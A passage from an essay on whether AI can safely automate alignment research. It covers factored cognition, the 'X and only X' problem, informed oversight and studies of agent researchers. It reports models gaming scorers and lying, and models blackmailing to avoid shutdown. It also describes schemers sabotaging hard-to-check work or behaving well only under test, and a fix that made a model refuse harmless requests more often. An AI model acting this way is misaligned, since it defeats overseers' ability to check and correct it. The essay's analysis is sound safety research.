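To show what can happen without a score, Yudkowsky described a different Go program. It starts with a neural network that plays Go and chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer. A second network learns to jump straight to the state that the first would reach after 100 rounds of thinking. The first network continues from there for another 200 rounds, the second learns to jump to that state as well, and the process repeats. The original network was trying to win, but that does not guarantee that the final one will be a superb player that is still trying to win.

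But suppose the original network stops improving after a while, however long it runs. Nothing in the procedure would reveal this, because the network's moves can't be checked against the results of games. Further rounds rely only on the network's own evaluations, which will either settle on one judgment or keep switching between several. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can get only as far as the original thinker would get with unlimited time.

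Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought people would eventually converge on answers good enough for the questions we face, even if each person had only a short time.

One of the reply's many assumptions is that a long succession of short-lived people can reach the same results as one person with unlimited time. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, it used people who each work for a day, and possibly started with agents less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that a society of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

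Christiano also assumes that thinking alone is enough to reach the truth. People who converged on the truth have usually had something other than their own thinking to correct them, as experiments did for the physicists who believed in the aether. The copies in HCH can consult one another, but copies of one person are likely to find the same wrong answer convincing.

There is little sign so far that people converge on questions about AI safety. Discussion didn't bring the researchers in the TASTE study closer to agreement overall, but they had far less time than Christiano had in mind, so the result can't show where they would have ended up with more. Even if people would eventually agree, a developer needs an answer before deploying the successor.

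### X and only X

Yudkowsky's third argument is about what a test can establish. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check the program by running it on a thousand scrambled cubes and counting the moves. But a program that also switched the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals would still solve every cube and get full marks.

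Yudkowsky calls solving the cube X and sending the signals Y. Developers can write a test for X and train a program against it. But they want a program made only for X, and they can't write a simple test for that, because they would have to rule out every possible Y, including those nobody has thought of. This also gives careless developers an advantage, because they can start training with the test for X while careful developers have to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky guessed that all the difficulties of this type together would plausibly add two years to a careful project.

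Passing every local check in the tree shows that a successor does X, but doesn't rule out that it also does some hidden Y. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's plan contained an interesting way around this problem, which was to copy people exactly. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person has only that person's properties, so it can't also do a hidden Y.

Real copies are imperfect, and how much this matters depends on the type of imperfection. A copy that behaved just like Christiano but was five IQ points less intelligent would probably be safe. But if developers knew only that nobody could tell the copy from a person in conversation, it could have any property that people can't detect by talking to it.

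Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem but didn't consider it plausible and wasn't relying on it. In Christiano's slightly different description of the problem, an AI that training selects only for doing X may turn out to be pursuing Y for its own reasons. Christiano proposed two steps. The first is to have an overseer that is smarter than the trainee and can see into its reasoning, for instance because a model that explains the trainee's decisions shares some of the trainee's internal parts. The second is to use methods for dealing with worst-case behaviour. Developers could look for situations in which the AI is especially likely to do harm, prove that it won't do harm, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano considered both steps hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. If Yudkowsky could show that one of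 them was impossible, Christiano would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

The first step is known as informed oversight, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why it isn't enough for the overseer to be smarter than the trainee. The overseer wants the trainee's output to be valuable, but the reward is only the overseer's estimate of that value. Training works as intended if the trainee can't predict in which direction the estimate will be wrong, because its best way to earn reward is then to produce something the overseer would value. If the trainee can predict where the overseer will be too generous, it can earn more reward by exploiting the error. A professor who knows far more than a first-year student may still give top marks to an essay copied from an obscure book, because only the student knows where the essay came from.

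Seeing the trainee's reasoning should help with this, just as watching the student write would help the professor. But a LessWrong commenter described a case in which it might not. Training may favour a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even though the trainee is thinking about something else and has no intention of fooling anyone. An overseer who looks for bad intentions in the reasoning won't find any.

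Informed oversight became a research programme of its own. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center. That month, the centre published a report on a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers couldn't catch it in a lie. The report described a series of training methods and how each might fail, and left the problem open.

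Among the worst-case methods, searching for situations in which a model behaves harmfully is now routine. Anthropic's automated auditing does this, but it covers only the scenarios it tries. A proof that the successor never misbehaves would cover every scenario, but it would require a precise definition of misbehaviour, which is close to the top-level criterion that people don't have.

### Wentworth's argument from ordinary companies

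Wentworth wrote the 2022 post to convey intuitions, and warned that it was an uncharitable, one-sided rant and that a considered judgement would usually be kinder. The post is still worth taking seriously because it draws on a kind of evidence that Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly left out.

Wentworth begins by arguing that people have tried to divide up thinking for a very long time, with a great deal of money at stake, and are bad at it. HCH looks to Wentworth like an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders answer that everyone in it would be honestly trying to help, but Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are too. Wentworth blames a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces between people's work, which good intentions don't fix. The post also cites Ought's disappointing experiment in which people worked on programming puzzles in relay.

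Writing a contract is a small example of the difficulty. A business owner knows what the contract is for but not how to write it, while a lawyer knows how to write it but has only a rough idea of what the owner wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to produce a much better contract than the two working together. The same goes for a product designer who can code, compared with a designer and an engineer working together, and for a customer who understands mortgages, compared with one who relies on a well-meaning salesman. The problem persists even though people have had centuries and strong financial reasons to fix it.

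The example bears on sandwiching, a type of experiment that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. In it, a person without expert knowledge tries to match a human expert by working with an AI model that has the knowledge. Wentworth liked the idea but thought that the case of the owner and the lawyer had already shown how such experiments would turn out. A commenter objected that sandwiching can test any method of supervising AI, and that splitting the problem is only one such method.

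Both sides agree that people can divide some work. Wentworth cites production lines and competitive markets as successes, and is more optimistic about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But a plan for aligning AI by splitting the task has to divide the subproblems too, at every level. Wentworth argues that the plan fails if there is even one that people can't divide without missing something crucial. If the task is split into 1,000 final subproblems and people have a 99.9% chance of being able to handle each one, the chance that they can handle them all is only about 37%, assuming the subproblems are independent.

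That claim is probably too strong. A subproblem that one person can judge doesn't need to be split, so the plan would fail only if some subproblem were both too big for one person and impossible to divide. In the example tree, the most likely one is working out how the test results depend on one another, because the person doing it needs to know how every result came about.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with experience of engineering projects, gave a similar account in the comments. Ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any one of them, but in Byrnes's experience they have to explain things to one another constantly, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. If they were replaced with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time, the project would collapse. Byrnes often had to work on the algorithms, the laser specifications, the chip specifications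 and the users' requirements, without being the best person for any of them. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes went away once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online debate about organising teams, includes the same claim, that design trade-offs work best "inside of a single head".

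In an earlier discussion, Byrnes compared ordinary thinking to a meeting in which someone sits quietly for half an hour, then speaks up when a colleague suggests an idea that the quiet person tried last week without success. In factored cognition, each person presents a report and leaves the room, so they can't speak up if something they know becomes important later. For example, a worker who helped write the successor's training data might recognise a sentence in a test transcript as something the model had memorised, but that worker finished days ago and never sees the transcript.

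This describes engineering projects well, but memories of them can't show how much thinking in general depends on a shared understanding. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that splitting can fail when subtasks lose context or come with incomplete instructions, and says that which tasks people can usefully split is still an open question.

### How copies differ from colleagues

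Wei Dai, another regular participant in these discussions, was also fairly sceptical about HCH but thought Wentworth had been too confident. Copies of one person share the same values and could in theory be unlimited in number, whereas real employees are expensive and have different interests, even if most of them want to help. Economists explain much about organisations, including why large firms exist, by assuming that people want different things. Most of the inefficiencies in their models would disappear if everyone had the same goal.

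Wentworth answered that people with a shared goal still have to find out what everyone else knows. Most of the startups Wentworth had worked for had about 20 people who were basically on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating about who could do what. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk they had taken on and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations largely stopped. The housemates had trusted one another all along, so dishonesty can't have caused the trouble. They had lacked a quick way to weigh the risk to the others against the value of an outing to the person who wanted it.

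Wei Dai wasn't persuaded. He argued that finding out what others know takes a lot of work, but a tree with unlimited free labour can do a lot of work. In his view, Wentworth had yet to explain why shared goals and free labour together wouldn't be enough.

Part of Wentworth's answer is that persuasive messages can spread up the tree whether or not they are true. Suppose that one copy, far down the tree, ignores its question and sends back an urgent and very persuasive message for the person at the top. The copy above finds it convincing and passes it on. This may be extremely rare, but if every copy can consult 100 others, three layers contain over a million copies. When several such messages meet, the most persuasive gets through, so the person at the top may receive the most persuasive message from the whole tree, even though nobody intended to select for persuasiveness.

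This also challenges Christiano's defence, because the tree carries out a search even though every copy is doing its best. Careful copies would watch for such messages, and Wentworth wasn't sure the problem would be fatal for a group that knew about it. Wentworth was also much more hopeful about a tree that could run experiments, since even a very persuasive false claim can fail a test.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest list of ways in which a tree of copies would differ from a real bureaucracy:

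- Typical employees of a bureaucracy don't seem to share its goals. A model trained to do one task well might have no career to protect.
- Developers can teach one model an elaborate way of working together and then copy the model, so the training costs the same for ten copies as for ten million. A company has to train each new employee.
- If each copy can ask two others, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a group of 2^100 members, or about 10^30. A group that large could use strategies that no human organisation has tried.
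- Large organisations attract rules from outside that small teams can ignore, and a tree of copies presumably wouldn't.

Wentworth accepted the second point and replied that, if so much depends on it, researchers should already be using human participants to test elaborate ways of working together. He thought the third point was weak, because bureaucracies appear to have worse problems as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for hope only if adding more copies helps at every stage.

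Shah and Wentworth disagreed less than the tone of the post suggests. Shah had predicted that Ought's relay would go badly, and Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he would alone. Shah expected a very large group of his own copies to manage too, if they had time to practise. Wentworth expected a large group of his copies to do fine, mainly because it would use only a few of them.

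Other commenters pointed to the success of large companies. One noted that nearly all the startups from the Y Combinator programme that had sold or gone public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Another commenter guessed from experience that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people produce ten times as much as one. That is a poor return for a company paying 100 salaries, but it might be plenty for a developer that can run copies of an AI cheaply, since amplification can work with small gains. However, the people in these teams talk to one another all day, so their output is weak evidence of what workers could do if each saw only one small piece of the task.

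### Safety and ability

Critics make two claims. The first, about safety, is that a group can be misaligned even if each of its members is aligned. The second, about ability, is that people can't divide hard thinking into small pieces without losing what makes it work. Critics often make both claims together, but either could be true without the other.

If alignment survives being split but hard thinking does not, a tree of well-meaning copies gives poor answers but does no harm itself. The danger is that developers will lose patience and use a more capable AI that nobody has split up. If only hard thinking survives, the tree solves hard problems and may use the solutions for something none of its members wanted.

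There is some evidence that the second combination can occur. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, acting as a business consultancy or a software company. Dividing the work made the teams better at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical standards set for them. Agents working on a narrow part of the problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole, as the Chinese Room comparison would suggest. Aligned agents also failed to correct misaligned ones, so some of the parts were faulty to begin with. These business projects were also very different from ten-minute questions with a person checking each answer.

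The two claims are also in tension. Yudkowsky's one-day workers are dangerous only if they invent something that none of them understands, and if Wentworth is right about ability, they won't manage to. A critic can still hold both claims by arguing that a divided system is always either too weak to be useful or too hard to understand to be trusted. Christiano hopes that a group can do much more than any one member while its members, between them, still understand what it is doing.

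Ability is much easier to test than safety. Researchers can give a divided group a puzzle with a known answer and see whether the group finds it. To test for safety, they have to look for effects they didn't ask for, which raises the problem of "X and only X" again.

The difference matters less when the task is to judge the successor. Failing to design a good tram line wastes the city's time, but a tree that can't think well enough to find the flaw in a safety argument may approve a misaligned system, even if everyone in it is honest and careful.

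## The case for handing over the measurable parts first

Carlsmith and Leike suggest starting with the parts of alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. A developer might do this even if they doubt that people can divide all of the research into parts. This order relies less on decomposition than Christiano's plan does, because nobody has to break the hardest judgements into parts at the start.

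Carlsmith is aiming for an AI that can safely do every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a startup builds first. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. It is probably much easier, and a developer with one could run many fast copies of it.

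### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The research that is easiest to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word on a web page. Work on making AI more capable has many numbers like this. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model flatters its users.

Results in normal science can't be judged by a single number. A biologist has to ask whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the data. Scientists argue about such questions, but they have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith gives two reasons for this record. Scientists can keep testing ideas against new experimental data, and mathematicians have reliable ways to check a proof. Progress is harder in fields without these advantages, such as economics, where researchers often can't run controlled experiments.

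In conceptual research, people can check a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements can last for generations. In alignment, conceptual work includes proposing methods that nobody can test yet, describing new ways an AI might become dangerous, and writing the overall argument that a system is safe.

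These categories depend on how people can check a result, not on how much insight went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

Much alignment research is normal science in this sense, and Carlsmith thinks it is unusually well suited to experiments. Researchers can quickly run the same model thousands of times, change its training and look at its internals. One of the essay's examples is the finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too, which anyone can check by repeating the training.

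Repeating an experiment doesn't show that it measured the right thing. If a file name reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming, the test will produce the same reassuring result every time. Carlsmith answers that competing interpretations usually lead to different predictions, which researchers can also test. They can only do this once somebody has thought of the other interpretation.

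### How the checkable part is meant to help with the rest

Suppose a developer has automated the empirical work. Carlsmith would use much of it to improve the ways people evaluate conceptual work.

Researchers could test methods of supervising AI on questions that already have answers. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps readers find errors they had missed. They could also ask the model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

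Another approach is to study the AI that produced the work. Carlsmith compares this to a manager reviewing an employee's code. A review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden. If the manager has strong evidence that the employee isn't hiding anything, the same review is good enough. Better ways to tell whether an AI is honest would make people's limited checks more useful.

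This approach relies on generalisation, which means that a model applies behaviour learned on some tasks to others. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a developer could build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, just as a developer might build an AI physicist without first making discoveries in physics. But he accepts that the safety argument for this AI would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. This task is the last branch of the example tree. Handing over the measurable parts first gives whoever does it better evidence, but doesn't make the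 task itself measurable.

A scheming AI would cause more trouble, because it could do honest work on levels 1 and 2, where people would catch it cheating, and sabotage level 3. Carlsmith says this kind of study doesn't work on schemers. The first AIs good enough for the job may not scheme, or developers may be able to detect and prevent scheming. As a frightening last resort, developers could use a schemer only for research they can check very thoroughly, which again favours empirical research.

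### Leike's evidence from 2025

Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. When he published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, he could also cite results.

Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough to write a memo inside Anthropic. Developers were making much heavier use of training by trial and error, and the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Over the next six months or so, each new Claude model behaved better than the last in Anthropic's automated audits, and models from OpenAI and Google improved as well. The remedies were simple. Some example data, training prompts and artificial data for the reward model cut what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, such as blackmail,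 to roughly zero.

The models might only have learned to recognise tests, though Leike thinks this had a fairly small effect. While training Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to notice it was being tested. The finished model noticed tests less often and behaved better.

Leike thinks people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He doesn't think they need to align a superintelligence directly. Several areas already have measures of progress, including automated audits for models in use and automated attacks for testing safeguards. Researchers normally rely on taste to choose an idea, but an AI could instead try many ideas, keep the best results and repeat those experiments several times.

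He also says his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, without really knowing why. Today's methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. Without that, he writes, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

Seth Herd, a researcher at the Astera Institute, draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same kind of record. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), he says that good behaviour in a chatbot is "very little evidence" of how more capable systems will behave when they work independently. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research alone, so there is no agreed criterion for deciding when to hand over the work.

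### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an alignment problem on which success can be measured. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI more capable than they are. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

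The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

```
        student taught by weak model  -  weak model
PGR = ---------------------------------------------------
      student trained on correct answers  -  weak model
```

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its teacher and 1 for a student as good as one trained on the correct answers. In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80% if trained on the correct answers. If training on the teacher's flawed answers brings the student to 75%, the PGR is 0.75, because the student has gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points.

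The main task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each could run experiments, use a shared forum, and send its attempts to a server for scoring. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the simpler methods the agents found trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them. It scored 0.68. The comparison with people slightly favors the agents, because they worked 800 hours in total, while two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112.

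The score also fell when the researchers moved the methods to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports these results for the two methods it tested:

| Method | Chat (where the agents developed it) | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | High | 0.75 | Worse than no gain |

Even 0.47 was double what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

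The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The problem was chosen for its clear, objective score, but people still had to check how the agents had earned their scores.

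### Ten failures, one at a time

In a larger study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods, with about half an hour of training per attempt.

The researchers scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks. For each one, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps gets 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve, the method gets zero.

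Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed these shares of the gap:

| Failure | What it means | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting the way a task is scored | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something it knows is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
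| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

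The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The comparison does show that agents can search for fixes far more cheaply than people can, at about $4 an hour against $150.

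Some agents cheated in this study too. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

### What it would mean to be free of all ten

This study itself relies on decomposition. Nobody could score "aligned" directly, so the researchers divided it into ten failures and scored each with a few benchmarks. The results show that agents can improve a benchmark score while barely reducing the failure it is meant to measure. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

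Using several benchmarks helped only partly. The researchers also ran Petri, an automated audit of the kind Leike relies on, which rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The winning method lowered the deception rating from 7.5 to 5.7, which is still far from honest. A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well, so a large part of the benchmark gains came with no improvement that the audit could detect.

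Fixing ten failures separately also doesn't produce one model with all ten fixed, because a fix for one failure can worsen another. The main experiments used five different small models, with each failure assigned to one of them. So the researchers also had agents work on ten problems at once, in two larger open models. Most of these problems, such as misinformation and emotional reliance, were not in the main study. Every problem improved in both models. On one of the models, the highest-scoring attempt scored 48 points, while the best acceptable one scored 22, but it also refused harmless requests more often, which was not one of the ten problems. The researchers rejected it because they had decided beforehand to measure refusals.

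They might have missed a side effect they hadn't thought to measure. Even in the main experiments, the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability didn't catch this because it could detect only larger drops.

The trial closest to the real task had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

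That is an impressive result for one model helping to align the next, and it resembles the small step between generations that Christiano had in mind. But Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours trying to do well on the same audit that supplied the final score. Chen and colleagues add that they treated and measured only ten failures, so the finding "does not directly apply to overall alignment".

A later successor could score perfectly on all ten and still have an eleventh failure. This is the same problem as Yudkowsky's "X and only X", with ten Xs instead of one. Chen and colleagues warn that a failure may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. A scheming successor could also get a perfect score by behaving well whenever it thought someone was testing it.

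Longer tests would help with some of this, but they are slow. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. If a failure appears only after days of independent work, each attempt takes days to score. The researchers therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### The test nobody can safely run

A bigger objection is that all these scores are substitutes for a result nobody can safely observe. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, testing a drug in a petri dish avoids the risk of killing a patient, but it is less informative than giving the patient the drug and may mislead.

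A developer training an AI to make money can move gradually to more direct but riskier tests. The AI could trade with pretend money, then with real money, then run a company. The developer can learn from even a bad loss and try again. But the most direct test of a successor AI is to give it a real chance to take over, and if it fails that test, there may be nobody left to try again.

Carlsmith agrees that this test is off limits but argues that experiments can be adequate without it. Scientists often predict things that nobody has observed yet. Similarly, someone who has never handed their friend Bob a butcher's knife can still be confident that he wouldn't stab them with it. Critics have to explain why the chance to take over would change an AI's behaviour so much that earlier evidence stops applying.

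That is a fair demand, but the comparison with Bob makes the worry look easier to dismiss than it is. People trust Bob partly because they have seen how thousands of other people behave around kitchen knives, and they have no such experience of AI systems with a real chance to seize power. There is also a specific reason to expect behavior to change, because an AI that wanted power would benefit from behaving well until it had that chance. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and hopes that research on detecting schemers will address it.

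How much the objection matters depends partly on the size of each step from one model to the next, which Griffin identifies as one of the underlying disagreements. If each successor differs only a little from a model that millions of people already use, the old evidence should mostly carry over. Leike expects this kind of gradual change. If a model can suddenly do things that no earlier model could, the developer will most need evidence about it at the point when the evidence from its predecessors is weakest.

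### Relying on generalisation

One response is to train an AI on research tasks that people can check and hope that it does equally good work on the rest. Anthropic suggests a version of this. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many areas, developers could use those methods to train AI to evaluate research that is harder to check, which would help automate that research too.

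Finding out whether it has worked is difficult. Imagine two AI researchers, one that has learned to do good research and another that has learned to produce research its reviewers approve of. On problems with known answers, reviewers approve only correct work, so both get full marks, and no number of such problems will tell them apart. They differ only on tasks where the reviewers are wrong, and there the reviewers will give the second a higher score.

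PGR has the same limitation. Its formula includes the score of a student trained on correct answers, so researchers can't calculate it for a task unless they know the correct answers. The researchers in the April study had an answer key for coding, so they could show that one method failed there. There is no such key for judging which safety research is worth doing, and the experts in the TASTE study often disagreed about that.

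Carlsmith's difficulty levels offer a partial way around this, because people can watch how performance changes from level 1 to level 2. If it drops sharply, they find out before relying on the AI at level 3. If it holds up, they still have to decide whether level 3 is a harder version of level 2 or a different kind of task. Moving from chat to coding halved the best method's score, and those tasks had far more in common with each other than either has with judging a successor.

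That decision is one of the leaves in the example tree, the question of how much good behaviour under test reveals about behaviour in use. It is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Automating everything around it can give a developer better information, but a developer who could make the decision reliably would already have much of the judgement that the plan was supposed to supply.

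## What happens when work is divided among people or models who see only a part

In late 2018, Ought tested factored cognition on people by having them write programs in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a computer program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to make 100 by adding at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to read earlier players' notes and code, add something useful and pass everything on to a newcomer. The website checks answers automatically, so the players could tell when they had finished.

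The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, about as long as solo work, and usually didn't solve it. But the time was spread unevenly. Fifteen of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, and a longer chain might have solved some of those.

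Four of the chains show how much the results varied:

| Problem | Turns | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | Wrong by about 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | Unsolved |

The 41 players on the last problem had nearly seven hours in total, more than four times the longest solo estimate. Their program tracked digits with a row of true-or-false flags, and one line set the flag for the first digit to false when it should have been true. The error was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a long program written by strangers, with only ten minutes to do so.

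One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn just to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which any programmer can do without knowing what the test is for.

Ought concluded that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than solo work on these problems. It hadn't compared the two rigorously, and it couldn't tell whether the problems, the mix of players or the software explained the result. Players might also have improved with practice. A relay also isn't much like the tree that Ought had in mind, because each player inherits the whole unfinished job rather than a separate question. In 2019 Ought moved on to software that showed each worker a single question.

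Turns in the relay experiment lasted ten minutes, and players solved the Prize Strings problem by building on each other's work, although a small group did much of the work overall. People often retell the experiment inaccurately, with five-minute turns and one strong player solving everything, a version based on a participant's account. Wentworth cites the relay as evidence against the whole idea of dividing up thinking, but it is better evidence of how badly untrained people hand over unfinished work.

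### Summarising a book from summaries

Summarising a novel is an easier job to divide. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a team at OpenAI managed by Leike and Christiano trained versions of GPT-3 to do it. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could read only about 1,500 at a time.

A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined about ten neighbouring summaries at a time for the model to summarise, and they repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. To supply some context, the program also showed the model its summaries of earlier parts of the story.

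People trained the model by writing summaries themselves and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which higher up the tree consisted of other summaries. They could therefore supervise a summary of a whole novel without reading it. Wu and colleagues calculated that collecting the same data from people who had read the books would cost over 50 times as much per example.

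The researchers paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and slightly more than 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but on average they scored much higher than the model's. The model's whole-book summaries also scored well below its summaries at any single step, because mistakes at every level ended up in the final version.

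Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Some errors came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with a clue in a mystery that matters only 200 pages later, or with a resentment that builds through small details across many chapters. Each detail would be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme would never reach the summary of the whole book.

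A careful person checking the "hand" summary against its passage might well have approved it. The researchers learned how far the full summaries fell short because they had readers who knew the books, but a developer has no one who knows a successor that well.

GPT-5 can take in roughly 200,000 words at once, so most novels no longer need to be split up. But a large body of evidence about a successor could easily be longer than any novel, so details that matter only in combination can still be missed.

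### A million steps without a mistake

EleutherAI, a research group, also tried splitting tasks for GPT-3. When the model worked through nested sums one operation at a time, its accuracy rose from 15% to 66% on the simplest kind and from 1.6% to 17% on the most deeply nested. But worked examples made almost no difference on word problems with five possible answers, where the model stayed at about 22% and guessing would have scored 20%. Those problems required the model to decide which calculations to do, and the examples often skipped that step.

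*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) deliberately separated these two abilities in a much larger experiment. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks, though a puzzle of that size takes only a few dozen moves.

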